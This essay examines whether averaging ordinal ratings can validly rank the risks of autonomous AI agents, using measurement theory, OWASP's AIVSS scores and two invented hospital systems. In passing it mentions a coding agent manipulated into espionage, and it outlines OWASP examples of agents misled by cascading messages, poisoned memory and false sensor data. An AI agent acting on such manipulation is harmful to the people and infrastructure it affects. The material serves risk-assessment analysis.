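# Can averaged ordinal ratings validly rank the risks of autonomous AI agents?

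## How the risks of AI agents are rated, and what gets averaged

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as using software tools, with limited human approval. For example, a chatbot can explain how to claim a refund, while an agent can look up the order, pay the refund and write to the customer. Somebody usually has to judge how risky an agent is before an organisation lets it do such things. A common method is to rate it on ordered levels such as low, medium and high, convert these to 1, 2 and 3, and average the numbers. Systems with higher averages are then considered riskier.

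Adding or averaging risk ratings for AI agents is a recent and spreading practice. Four scoring methods add or average several ratings of an agent, an action or a security flaw: those in *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025), *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) and *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026), and AIVSS, from the software-security organisation OWASP. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) instead averaged the severity judgements of a panel of 272 experts.

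### Agents, risk and severity

The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that researchers have used it in disparate ways since the 1970s, and the leading companies still differ. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition emphasizes language models that direct their own processes and choice of tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent handles uncertain outcomes and may delegate tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. The definitions roughly agree that an agent acts without a person approving each action, and for rating risk this matters more than their differences.

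*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) points out that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, whereas an agent can cause it directly, for instance by hacking a website. Liu and colleagues describe a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated the company's coding agent, Claude Code, into spying on roughly 30 targets. The agent carried out about 80 to 90 per cent of the attack by itself.

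Risk here combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, which is its severity. When both have numbers, they are usually multiplied, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a million dollars is an expected loss of ten thousand. Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, advises organisations to set priorities by likelihood-weighted impact. Schemes for rating agents rarely do this. Most of what they rate is properties of the system that affect likelihood or severity, rather than likelihood or severity themselves. For example, a mistake is more likely to go through if nobody watches the agent, and it does more harm if nobody can reverse the agent's actions.

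### Why assessors use levels

The most obvious reason is a shortage of data. According to Computer Weekly's account of the International AI Safety Report 2026, data on how common and how severe AI harms are remain limited for the vast majority of risks. Agents also change quickly. A failure rate measured in spring, on one model with one set of tools, may no longer hold for the same product in autumn. OWASP wants assessors to rate a system again whenever it gains new tools, models, memory or outside connections. An assessor can redo a set of levels in an afternoon, while a statistical study takes longer.

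The harms also differ in kind, and a loss of money, a leak of medical records and a death have no common unit. Levels offer a way around this, because a rubric (a written description of what each level means) can place unlike harms at the same level. In the five-level severity scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts, "catastrophic" covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democratic norms or privacy on the scale of a civilisation. They concede that harms at the same level may not match, since a lasting authoritarian takeover might belong nearer to a hundred million deaths than to one million. The wording of the rubric therefore still has to compare unlike harms, and fewer people will look for the comparison there.

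### From a rubric to a ranked list

A dimension is one aspect on which an assessor rates a risk. Here is a rubric with four dimensions. The first three rows paraphrase entries in Liu and colleagues' twelve-dimension rubric. The last row is Aldridge and Krawciw's "policy mutability rate", with wording made up for this example.

| Dimension | Low (code 1) | Medium (code 2) | High (code 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
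| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts; a person can step in | The agent acts with no real-time oversight |
| Difficulty of undoing harm | Fully reversible | Partly reversible | Irreversible or cascading |
| Reach of harm | One user or a small group | A team or department | The whole organisation or the public |
| Freedom of the rules to change | Fixed until people release a new version | The agent adjusts its settings within limits | The agent rewrites its instructions without review |

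For each dimension, the assessor picks the description that best fits the system. That gives a level, such as "high", which has a numerical code, in this case 3. The assessor can defend the level by pointing to the system and the rubric, but can defend the code only by pointing to the column heading. An irreversible action would be just as irreversible if its code were 5. On the severity scale of Saeri and colleagues, a loss of between $1 million and $100 million is "substantial", the third level, and one of between $100 million and $10 billion is "severe", the fourth, so an increase of one in the code corresponds to a hundredfold increase in both limits of the range.

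The rest is arithmetic. The assessor adds the codes, divides by the number of dimensions, does the same for every other system and sorts the results. Liu and colleagues worked out such averages for typical agents of seven types. Self-directed agents came highest, at 2.33, followed by agents that call outside software services, at 2.08, and then physical systems, at 1.92. Assistants that look up and summarise documents shared the bottom place, at 1.17. The physical group includes self-driving cars and surgical robots, so by the average alone a program that queries other programs outranks a machine that cuts into people. (Their scheme does not rely on the average alone, and all three of the top types end up in its highest tier.)

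People use these numbers to approve actions, prioritize repairs and choose a system's controls. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest sample thresholds on a 0-to-100 scale, with actions that score below 30 going ahead automatically and those above 60 going to a human. OWASP recommends its final ranking as the main guide to which flaws a team should fix first. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, a low-tier system needs documentation and audit logs, while one in the highest tier may need outside validation and a board decision. Reviewers and engineers have limited time, so when a system is ranked too high, they have less time for those that should have ranked above it.

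### Three different averages

"The average rating" can refer to different operations, and a defence of one often doesn't apply to another. If the codes are 1 and 3, the mean is 2, or "medium".

The two codes might come from two experts who rated the same thing, such as how hard it would be to undo an agent's mistakes. If one answered low and the other high, at least one of them is wrong, and a test of the backups might show which. The mean is then a compromise between their answers. Saeri and colleagues average over raters in this way when they report a mean severity for each of 24 AI risks. The usual justification is that if the experts err in different directions, their errors partly cancel.

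An assessor might also watch the same agent in two test runs, the first harmless and the second seriously harmful, and rate both correctly. Averaging the two ratings would make the agent look moderately harmful, although neither run was moderately harmful and the agent did serious harm in half of them. An average over test runs or past incidents summarises an agent's behaviour but leaves out how much it varies. The Tool Dexterity Index, one of the measures that Lassiter and Bent collect, works this way, though it measures skill and not harm. An agent earns +1 each time it makes the best use of a tool, −0.5 when it ignores a better tool and −1 when it misuses one. The index is the sum divided by the number of opportunities, so an agent that uses one tool perfectly and misuses the next scores zero.

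In the remaining case, the 1 is a rating for autonomy and the 3 is a rating for how hard it is to undo harm. Both ratings are again right, but they concern different things, so there is no single fact for them to disagree about. Averaging them to 2 assumes that a person's approval of every action makes up, level for level, for the fact that the actions are irreversible. That may be a sensible judgment about priorities, but asking more experts or running more tests will not confirm it. Most of the agent schemes depend on this kind of average over dimensions, which the case for pooling experts does not support.

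In practice, assessors take averages of averages. For example, five colleagues might rate an agent on four dimensions, after which someone averages the five ratings on each dimension and then averages the four results. Satta Chiris and Mishra first take a weighted average over the contexts in which an agent might perform an action, and then combine the dimensions. A final score of 2.4 may therefore combine a guess about facts, a summary of varied behaviour and a judgement about priorities, and nobody can tell from the score how much each contributed.

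### Systems X and Y

Two invented systems will make the difficulty concrete. Both work in the same hospital.

X frees storage in one department by deleting old scans. It deletes without asking, no one watches while it runs, and deleted scans can't be recovered. Its mistakes affect only that department, and its rules change only when the hospital's engineers release a new version.

Y maintains the hospital's public web pages, which cover topics such as how to prepare for an operation and whom to call at night. It publishes changes by itself while a staff member watches and can step in. Staff can restore a wrong page in minutes, but some patients may already have followed it. Each night Y rewrites its own instructions based on visitors' comments, and no one reviews the changes.

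Take the dimensions in the order of the table, with higher codes worse throughout. X then has the ratings (3, 3, 2, 1) and Y has (2, 2, 3, 3). If all four dimensions carry equal weight, the means are:

- X: (3 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 2.25
- Y: (2 + 2 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 2.5

Y therefore ranks as the riskier system, but reasonable people could disagree, and the averages do little to help them decide. X can destroy the only record of how a tumour looked two years ago, and quite possibly nobody would notice until a doctor looked for it. A wrong instruction from Y about fasting before surgery could reach every patient on the list, and the version of Y running tonight is different from the one staff tested last month.

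X is one level worse than Y on autonomy and on difficulty of undoing harm, while Y is one level worse on reach and two levels worse on the freedom of its rules to change. Without that last dimension, the order flips, with X averaging about 2.67 and Y about 2.33. X ranks second because the average lets its frozen rules offset the permanent loss of scans.

This small gap could determine which controls a system must have. Aldridge and Krawciw provisionally propose making certain engineering controls, including drift monitoring and an emergency stop, mandatory at a score of 2.5, but they let each institution choose the weights. A hospital that chose equal weights and coded the two systems as above would have to fit those controls to Y but could run X without them.

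### How such a ranking can fail

Suppose the hospital's risk officer reports that Y is riskier than X. One possible problem is that this ranking depends on arbitrary codes. Low, medium and high have only an order, so coding them as 1, 2 and 3 is one choice among many, and using the same three numbers on every dimension is a further choice. If a different set of codes that kept the levels in the same order would rank X above Y, then the officer's ranking reflects the choice of codes rather than the risks of X and Y.

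The ranking may also reflect trade-offs that the hospital does not want. Averaging lets a good rating on one dimension offset a bad rating on another, at a rate set by the weights. The hospital may accept this, or it may hold that nothing about X's rules can make up for the destruction of patient records. The second view is close to that of Liu and colleagues, who want no amount of low-risk properties to offset a high-risk one. Better numbers will not settle the question, because it depends on what the hospital cares about.

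The ranking may also fail to track harm. Even if the codes had a sound basis and the hospital endorsed every trade-off, systems like Y might still do less damage over the years than systems like X. Only a record of what happened could show this, and assessors turned to levels in the first place because that record is thin for agents. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own study, where the panel means summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies of real events.

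A ranking can fail in one of these ways and not in the others. It may stay the same whatever numbers are assigned to the ratings and yet predict nothing. A ranking based on arbitrary numbers may still separate dangerous systems from safe ones well enough to be useful. Whether an averaged rating validly ranks risk therefore depends on the mathematics, the trade-offs the organisation will accept, and what the agents go on to do.

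## Ordinal scales and the test of meaningfulness

One can check whether the risk officer's ranking depends on the codes by replacing 1, 2 and 3 with other numbers in the same order and averaging again. Measurement theorists use this check to define meaningfulness, building on a 1946 classification of scales.

### Four types of scale

In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether sensations such as loudness can be measured. Its 19 members disagreed about as much at the end as at the start. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) argued that the real disagreement was over the meaning of "measurement". He defined it as any assignment of numbers to things according to a rule, and classified the resulting scales by how far the numbers could be changed without making the scale unfit for its purpose.

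| Scale | Changes that do no damage | Example | Summaries it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any swap of numbers, so long as different things keep different numbers | Numbers on football shirts | Most common value |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | Mean, standard deviation |
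| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Length, weight | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |

Each row also allows the summaries in the rows above it. The mean first appears at the interval scale, where equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. For example, 10, 15 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50, 59 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The rise from the first temperature to the third is twice the rise from the first to the second on both scales. But the third number is twice the first only in Celsius, so that ratio doesn't show that there is twice as much heat.

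A scale's type depends on the measurement procedure as well as the property being measured. Someone who tests which minerals scratch which others learns only their order of hardness. Other tests, such as Brinell and Vickers, measure hardness on a ratio scale, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. Risk, likewise, does not have to be measured on an ordinal scale. A hospital that counted the records its agents destroyed would have a ratio scale for that one kind of harm. An assessor who picks the best fit from three descriptions learns only where the system falls among them.

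According to Stevens, if a scale still serves its purpose after someone squares its values, it is not even an interval scale. The hospital's rubric is not an interval scale by this test. If its columns were headed 1, 4 and 9 instead of 1, 2 and 3, every description would stay in the same column and every assessor would choose as before.

### Meaningful comparisons

A statement is *meaningful*, in the technical sense, if replacing each scale in it with another acceptable version never changes whether the statement is true. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009) takes this definition from the measurement theorist Fred Roberts. A meaningful statement can still be false. The truth of a meaningless statement depends on an arbitrary choice between acceptable versions of a scale, even if the statement is easy to understand. *Meaningless Statistics* (Marcus-Roberts and Roberts,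 1987) applied this test to the controversy over whether the type of a scale limits the statistics that people may use on it. Some statisticians reject such a limit outright.

Marichal illustrates ordinal scales with one that several cities use for air quality, where 1 is unhealthy, 2 unsatisfactory, 3 acceptable, 4 good and 5 excellent. He points out that the numbers 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23 would work equally well. Suppose one city has three acceptable days in a row, and another has two unsatisfactory days and a good one. With the usual codes, the means are 3 and about 2.67, so the first city had the better air. With the alternative codes, they are 8 and about 9.67, so the second city had the better air.

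The median day is acceptable in the first city and unsatisfactory in the second under any codes that keep the same order, because such recoding doesn't change which day is in the middle of the sorted list. The mean also depends on the gaps between the codes. Compared with three acceptable days, the second city's two unsatisfactory days lower its total by two points under either set of codes. Its good day raises the total by one point under the usual codes and by seven under the alternative ones.

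When the number of ratings is even, there are two middle ratings, and people usually take the point halfway between them as the median. This is interpolation, which Stevens objected to on an ordinal scale because the distances between categories are unknown. It is safer to report the lower or the upper of the two. In order, X's ratings are 1, 2, 3, 3 and Y's are 2, 2, 3, 3, so the lower median is medium for both systems and the upper median is high for both. Recoding the categories doesn't change which one is the median here, but the median doesn't distinguish the two systems.

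Stevens granted that means of ordinal data often lead to useful results, but wrote that they are in error to the extent that the intervals are unequal. The practical question is how unequal the intervals must be before a ranking changes. Anyone with the ratings can calculate this for one published method of scoring agents.

### Recoding the OWASP score

That method is OWASP's AIVSS. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and the vendor Spektion still gave 0.8 as the version number in mid-2026.

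An assessor starts from a security flaw's conventional severity score, a number from 0 to 10 that security teams already use for ordinary software. Call it B. The assessor then rates ten features of the agent that could make the flaw more dangerous, including its autonomy, its tools, its memory and its ability to modify itself. Each feature gets 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is partial and 1 if it is full. These ratings close part of the gap between B and 10:

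score = [B + (10 − B) × (sum / 10) × T] × M

The sum divided by ten is the mean of the ten codes. T is a threat multiplier, equal to 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if nobody has reported an exploit. OWASP makes 0.97 the default, reasoning that a demonstration is almost as bad as an attack because many attacks on agents are written in ordinary language and attackers can use AI tools to turn a published description into a working attack.

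M is the mitigation factor, which is 1 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional, but it limits the score of a flaw with strong defences to at most 6.7. All ten of OWASP's worked examples set T to 0.97 and M to 1, so the score is B + (10 − B) × (sum / 10) × 0.97.

In the example of cascading failures, an attacker sends a message through a customer-service agent that causes errors in the agents behind it. B is 7.1, six features are full and four are partial, so the features sum to 8 and the score is 7.1 + 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97, or about 9.35. In the impersonation example, someone uses a deepfake and an agent to extort money from a chief executive, and the score is 9.29. In a third example, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a water plant, and the agent shuts off the city's supply. The score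 is 9.16. OWASP publishes the three scores rounded to one decimal place, as 9.4, 9.3 and 9.2.

The rubric does not place "partial" halfway between the other two levels. For memory, partial means that the agent remembers things only within a session. For work with other agents, it means limited coordination with one or two known agents, and for self-modification, it means that the agent can rewrite its own instructions or settings but not its tools. The value of 0.5 for partial can therefore be replaced by m, any number between 0 and 1. The score for cascading failures then becomes 7.1 + 2.9 × 0.97 × (6 + 4m) / 10, or about 8.788 + 1.125m. The table shows the same calculation for four other examples.

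| Example | B | Score with "partial" coded m | m = 0.25 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.788 + 1.125m | 9.07 | 9.35 | 9.63 |
| Impersonation | 7.4 | 9.165 + 0.252m | 9.23 | 9.29 | 9.35 |
| Water supply | 6.9 | 8.704 + 0.902m | 8.93 | 9.16 | 9.38 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 8.244 + 1.222m | 8.55 | 8.86 | 9.16 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.698 + 0.766m | 6.89 | 7.08 | 7.27 |

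OWASP codes a partial rating as m = 0.5, which ranks cascading failures first, impersonation second and the water supply third. If m is below about 0.43, impersonation ranks first. If m is above about 0.71, the water supply overtakes impersonation. The score for cascading failures depends so much on m because it includes four partial ratings, while the score for impersonation includes one. An assessor who thought that a partial feature added 40 per cent of the danger of a full one, rather than OWASP's 50, would hardly seem to disagree with OWASP, but would rank impersonation first.

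The threat multiplier has the same weakness, since its three levels are also ordinal. If "partial" stays at 0.5, any code below about 0.81 for a flaw with a working demonstration ranks impersonation ahead of cascading failures.

Still, most of the ranking holds. Of the 45 pairs formed by the ten worked examples, 39 keep their order before rounding for every m between 0 and 1, and the other six swap places somewhere in that range. The choice of codes mainly affects the order of examples whose scores were already close, which is roughly what Stevens's remark about unequal intervals would suggest.

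### Severity bands

In a section on ordinal and interval scales, OWASP warns that the step from 5 to 6 need not represent the same increase in real damage as the step from 9 to 10. It tells assessors not to average scores across findings, because averaging ordinal values yields a number with "no meaningful interpretation". But this warning covers only the finished scores. The formula averages the ten feature ratings, which the same document also describes as ordinal.

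Its other advice is to read scores by band. Critical runs from 9.0 to 10, High from 7.0 to 8.9, Medium from 4.0 to 6.9, and Low is anything below 4.0. A team should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, since both are Critical, but act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2. This helps because each of the six swaps is between two findings that are both Critical at the time, so a team that ignored differences within bands would never notice them. No value of m makes two findings trade bands.

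Changing m can move a single finding into a different severity band. In OWASP's memory manipulation example, a disgruntled employee poisons the database that a public-relations agent relies on. The published score is 8.9, which is High, but once m reaches about 0.58, the score rounds to 9.0 and the finding becomes Critical. Lowering m moves three other findings down a band. Goal manipulation drops from High to Medium when m falls below about 0.33. The water supply finding drops from Critical to High below about 0.27, and so does the cascading failures finding below about 0.14. The other six findings stay in their bands throughout.

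So with "partial" coded as 0.5, memory manipulation and the water-supply attack are in different bands and a team should treat them differently, but changing the code to 0.6 puts them in the same band, and the team should then treat them alike. Bands remove the false precision of the decimals, but the scores still depend on the codes, so a small recoding can move a finding near a cut-off into another band.

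A result that holds under every recoding can still look doubtful for other reasons. Goal manipulation ranks last of the ten risks for every m between 0 and 1, yet contributors surveyed by OWASP in December 2025 placed it among the three most severe. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the worked example describes a mild case in which an assistant gives inaccurate answers, while the survey asked about the whole category. OWASP also reports that the contributors' average scores for the ten risks differed by at most 31 per cent of the range, and takes this as support for a score with many factors. That percentage is a difference between average ratings, so it also depends on the codes assigned to them.

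### Rules that survive on one shared scale

If means fail the test, it is natural to ask what passes it. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, collect the theorems that answer this. Suppose that several ratings lie on the same ordinal scale and a rule F combines them into one overall rating on that scale. The rule is *order-invariant* if it makes no difference whether someone recodes the ratings before applying it or recodes the result afterwards. In symbols, for every recoding φ that keeps the order,

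F(φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ)) = φ(F(x₁, …, xₙ)).

The mean fails the test of meaningfulness. With low, medium and high coded as 1, 2 and 3, a low and a high rating average to medium. If high is coded as 6 instead, the same two ratings average 3.5, which is above the 2 for medium.

Suppose also that the rule is non-decreasing, so that a worse rating never improves the result, and that no code has a fixed value at the top or bottom of the scale. Then the order-invariant rules are exactly those built by selecting ratings and taking minimums and maximums. For instance, a rule could take the milder of the ratings for reach and difficulty of undoing harm, then return the worse of that rating and the one for autonomy. If the rule must also treat all the ratings alike, only the *order statistics* remain, which are the worst rating, the second worst and so on down to the mildest. They include the median when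 the number of ratings is odd.

Suppose a rule returned a value that was not among the ratings it received. An order-preserving recoding could then change that value while leaving all the ratings unchanged. Applying the rule to the recoded ratings would give the original value, but recoding the rule's output would give a different one, so the rule would not be order-invariant. An order-invariant rule must therefore return one of its inputs, and because it can use only their order, a rule that also treats the inputs alike can select only by rank.

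This requirement may be too strict for an organisation that only wants to rank its agents. It doesn't need the overall result to be a level such as "medium", and might only need comparisons to come out the same way after every recoding. Marichal and Mesiar also cover this weaker requirement, and the mean still fails. The ratings 3 and 5 have a mean of 4, which is lower than the mean of 4.5 for 1 and 8. If 3 is recoded as 4 and 5 as 7, while 1 and 8 stay the same, the first pair's mean becomes 5.5 and the order reverses. The non-decreasing rules that pass are the same minimums and maximums, with their results relabelled in a way that either preserves their order or gives them all the same value.

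The theorems concern rules that work on any ordinal scale, however many levels it has. An organisation that has settled on three levels could avoid the theorems' restrictions by writing a table that gives an overall level for each combination of ratings. It could declare, for instance, that low and high together make medium. The table contains no numerical codes, so recoding the levels cannot change its results. Two ratings allow 19,683 such tables, but only four follow from a rule that works on every scale: taking the first rating, the second rating, the milder one or the worse one.

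All the other tables contain judgements that don't follow from the order of the levels, and somebody has to defend each cell. Adding up codes fills in the cells without anyone examining them. A table would need 81 cells for the hospital's four dimensions and 59,049 for OWASP's ten features.

A particular comparison of means can still pass the test, even though the theorems rule out the mean as a general rule. Let the codes for low, medium and high be any a < b < c, the same on all four dimensions. X's ratings add up to a + b + 2c and Y's to 2b + 2c. The difference, b − a, is always positive, so Y has the higher mean under every shared recoding. Both systems have two highs and a medium, but Y's fourth rating is a medium and X's is a low, so Y stochastically dominates X. On a shared scale, then, "Y has a higher mean than X" is a meaningful statement, and the officer's ranking does not depend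 on the choice of 1, 2 and 3.

### A separate scale for each dimension

That calculation treated X's "high" for autonomy and Y's "high" for reach as the same level of one scale. This assumption is natural when several raters answer the same question with the same rubric, because "high" has a single description. But the dimensions in the hospital's rubric share only the three rating words, and nobody has argued that high autonomy is exactly as bad as high reach.

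Having the same range does not put two scores on the same scale either. Examination marks and Celsius temperatures can both run from 0 to 100, but their mean would be of little use. In an earlier version of *AIVSS*, 0.5, the score started from the plain mean of the conventional severity score and the sum of the ten features. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, uses that version and justifies taking the mean because both numbers run from 0 to 10.

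If the scales are independent, an assessor may recode each dimension separately, and very few rules survive. Marichal and Mesiar report that, without fixed codes at the ends, comparisons survive only when the rule uses a single dimension or gives every system the same result. A rule that treats all dimensions alike must therefore give every system the same result. Even the maximum fails, because recoding can change which system it ranks higher. X and Y each have a worst rating of high, but if the hospital codes high as 6 on autonomy and difficulty of undoing harm, and as 3 on the other two dimensions, X's maximum is 6 and Y's is 3. If it swaps those codes, the order is reversed.

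The same recoding overturns the officer's ranking. Code the levels of the first two dimensions as 1, 2 and 6, and leave 1, 2 and 3 on the others:

- X: (6 + 6 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 3.75
- Y: (2 + 2 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 2.5

X now leads by a wide margin. Any code above 3.5 for "high" on those two dimensions, not just 6, would reverse the ranking. A hospital might well choose such a code, since the step from partly reversible to irreversible harm could easily matter more than the step before it.

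Changing the codes can also change the ranking of OWASP's examples. Cascading failures score higher than the water-supply attack as long as "partial" has the same code for all ten features. But partial reliance on natural language and partly unpredictable behaviour might be nearly as dangerous as the full versions, which would justify a code of 0.9, while limited tools, limited changes of identity and limited self-modification might add little, which would justify a code of 0.1. With these codes, and partial memory still at 0.5, cascading failures score about 9.0 and the water-supply attack about 9.4.

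The theorem for independent scales is less strict if the codes at both ends are fixed and only those in between can vary, as when m replaced 0.5. A rule may then also use whether a rating is at the top or the bottom, for example by counting the dimensions on which a system is rated high. X and Y have two highs each, so this count ties them. Counting the lows would put Y ahead, because X has one and Y has none. But a count gives every dimension equal weight, and the ratings again do not show whether unreviewed changes to an agent's rules should count as much as the permanent loss of scans.

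To defend ranking Y above X without defending particular codes, the hospital would have to show that its levels correspond across dimensions. It could rewrite the rubric so that each level refers to the same kind of consequence, much as the severity scale used by Saeri and colleagues lists deaths alongside financial losses. "High" might then mean, on every dimension, that a typical mistake would harm a patient before anyone could step in. The assessor would have to rate both systems again, and the new ratings might differ from the current (3, 3, 2, 1) for X and (2, 2, 3, 3) for Y.

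## The argument against averaging, premise by premise

Recoding can reverse the order of X and Y, and it can reorder OWASP's examples. Critics of averaging build a general argument on cases like these:

1. Severity ratings carry only order.
2. A ranking is valid only if it survives every recoding that keeps the order.
3. Rankings by mean do not always survive.
4. So rankings by mean are not valid in general.

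Recoding the ratings with different numbers in the same order can change a ranking by mean. This premise is mathematical, and one counterexample proves it. The premise that ratings carry only order is a claim about assessors, who supposedly know that "high" is worse than "medium" but not how much worse. The premise that a valid ranking must stay the same under every such recoding is a claim about validity, and no theorem can settle it.

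Larroulet Philippi's *Against Prohibition* calls this the strongest argument for the textbook rule against drawing conclusions from averages of ordinal ratings. Methodologists often state that rule without exceptions, but the argument applies only when renumbering the categories, while keeping their order, can change which average is higher. In a 1974 comparison by the economist Richard Easterlin, 4 per cent of the richest group of Americans were "not very happy", against 13 per cent of the poorest. The share who were at most "fairly happy" was 41 per cent in the richest group and 68 per cent in the poorest. The richest group stochastically dominates the poorest, so its mean is higher under any numbering that keeps the categories in order.

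### How often the codes decide

A rubric with four dimensions and three levels allows 81 different sets of ratings, which form 3,240 pairs. If all four dimensions share one scale, 2,615 of the pairs have an order that no recoding can reverse. Another 279 always tie, because both systems have the same levels on different dimensions. The order of the remaining 346 pairs, about one in nine, depends on the numbers assigned to the levels.

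If the hospital may recode each dimension separately, the order of two systems is safe only when one is at least as bad as the other on every dimension. This is true of 1,215 pairs. For the other 2,025, the order depends on the codes. X and Y are one of many pairs whose order is safe on a shared scale but not on separate ones.

These counts weight all combinations of ratings equally, but real agents are unlikely to be spread so evenly. If the agents that nobody watches also tend to have the widest reach, more pairs will be clear-cut. Still, the argument is much stronger against averages across different dimensions than against averages on a single scale.

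### Do the levels carry only order?

Larroulet Philippi (2022) argues in *On Measurement Scales* that the distinction between ordinal and interval scales is too coarse. Most people who use a scale know more than the order of its levels but don't know that its steps are equal. For example, a researcher might know that the steps differ but that none is three or more times as large as another, which is enough to rule out many recodings.

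The paper tries to describe an ordinal scale in terms of a researcher's degrees of belief. To justify a ban on all averages, the researcher would have to be certain that the steps are so unequal that a difference in means is no evidence. If ignorance is modelled another way, the researcher would have to consider every degree of inequality possible. Few people are in either position. Friedrich Mohs, whose scratch test for minerals is the standard example of an ordinal scale, believed that its steps were not very different apart from the last one, and later measurements largely confirmed this. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, quotes a similar remark by Abelson and Tukey: "ordinarily, one possesses something more than rank-order information".

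Knowing which step on the scale is larger can be enough to determine which mean is higher. Suppose the hospital runs X and Y twice each and rates the harm from every run on the same three-level scale. X does low harm once and high harm once, while Y does medium harm both times. Their means are equal with the codes 1, 2 and 3. With any codes a < b < c, X has the higher mean if a + c > 2b. This is equivalent to c − b > b − a, so the hospital only needs to know that the step from medium to high is larger than the step from low to medium. If medium harm is a postponed appointment and high harm is a death, the step from medium to high is clearly larger, and the hospital doesn't need to know by how much.

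The same knowledge does not always settle which mean is higher. If X does low harm and Y does medium harm in a third run, X has two lows and a high, and Y has three mediums. X then has the higher mean only if the upper step is more than twice the lower one. Y has the higher mean with the codes 1, 2 and 3.5, while X does with 1, 2 and 5, and both sets of codes are consistent with everything the hospital knows.

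Larroulet Philippi describes the opposite case, in which researchers know that the steps between levels never get larger towards the top of the scale. Comparing means on such a scale requires only second-order stochastic dominance, a weaker condition than first-order dominance. Some comparisons require even less. In an example from *Against Prohibition*, one set of minerals has hardness levels 1, 2, 3 and 8, and another has 2, 2, 3 and 3. Neither set dominates the other, but the first has the higher mean if the distance from level 3 to level 8 exceeds the distance from level 1 to level 2.

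Knowledge of this kind can also settle the comparison of X and Y on the hospital's four dimensions, even if each has its own scale. Suppose the hospital makes two judgements:

- Going from partly reversible to irreversible harm is worse than going all the way from fixed rules to rules that the agent rewrites without review.
- Losing the person who can step in is at least as bad as extending the reach of harm from one department to the public.

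X ranks above Y under any codes consistent with both judgements. By contrast, knowing only that no step is three or more times as large as another does not determine the order. Y ranks higher if all steps are equal, but X ranks higher if the two steps on which X is worse are twice as large as the others.

A measurement theorist can reply that in-between scales lack a formal basis. *On Measurement Scales* cites results by Louis Narens from 1981 that cast doubt on whether anyone could supply one. Larroulet Philippi avoids the problem by defining a scale through what researchers believe about its steps. The better reply is that an assessor's tick under "high" does not record those beliefs, so somebody has to add them and defend them. The objection therefore reduces the number of recodings to test, but even after the hospital has added its two judgements, its ranking must still hold under every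 recoding that remains.

### Must a ranking survive every recoding?

Other critics reject the test itself. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) retells the best-known attack, a comic note that Lord published in 1953. In the note, a professor who sells football shirt numbers is accused of selling unusually low ones to the freshmen. The professor protests that the numbers are only labels. A statistician, who remarks that "the numbers don't know where they came from", averages them anyway to test the accusation.

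The statistician is right because the freshmen were complaining about the numbers on their shirts, which the sophomores had laughed at for being low. Nobody inferred that the freshmen were worse at football. Mayo-Wilson (2025), in *Measured Inference*, distinguishes generally between a statistical hypothesis, which concerns the recorded numbers, and a research hypothesis, which concerns whatever those numbers are supposed to reflect. Suppose a chief executive asks 50 employees to rate their satisfaction with the company's sexual harassment policies from 1 to 7, and the means are 3.2 for men and 2.1 for women. A test can show that men and women answer differently without any theory of measurement. Conclusions about their attitudes, or about who is likely to leave, need further assumptions or data.

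The risk officer is in the same position as the chief executive. Y's codes do have the higher mean, just as the freshmen did have low numbers, but this does not establish which system is riskier, which is what the hospital wants to know.

Velleman and Wilkinson go further and argue that a scale's type depends on the question being asked. In their example, the organisers of a reception handed out numbered raffle tickets at the door, and ticket 126 won. One guest compared the winning number with her own ticket, using it as a label. She then looked around and remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, using it as a count. Both uses were correct, but the second was correct only because the organisers had given out the tickets in order, starting from 1. No comparable fact about the hospital's rubric justifies treating its 1, 2 and 3 as counts.

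Even good scales can give conflicting means. Suppose two vans cover a 60-kilometre route at 20 and 100 kilometres an hour, and two others both drive at 50. The first pair has the higher mean speed, 60 against 50, but the longer mean journey time, 1.8 hours against 1.2. Velleman and Wilkinson cite the choice between speed and duration as evidence that an interval scale doesn't guarantee a stable answer. Hand replies that speed and duration are different things, and people should average the one they care about. If they treat both as signs of some third thing, such as how well the drivers perform, they can infer only the drivers' order on it from the numbers. Codes for autonomy or reach are likewise signs of risk, so I think Hand's reply counts against the officer.

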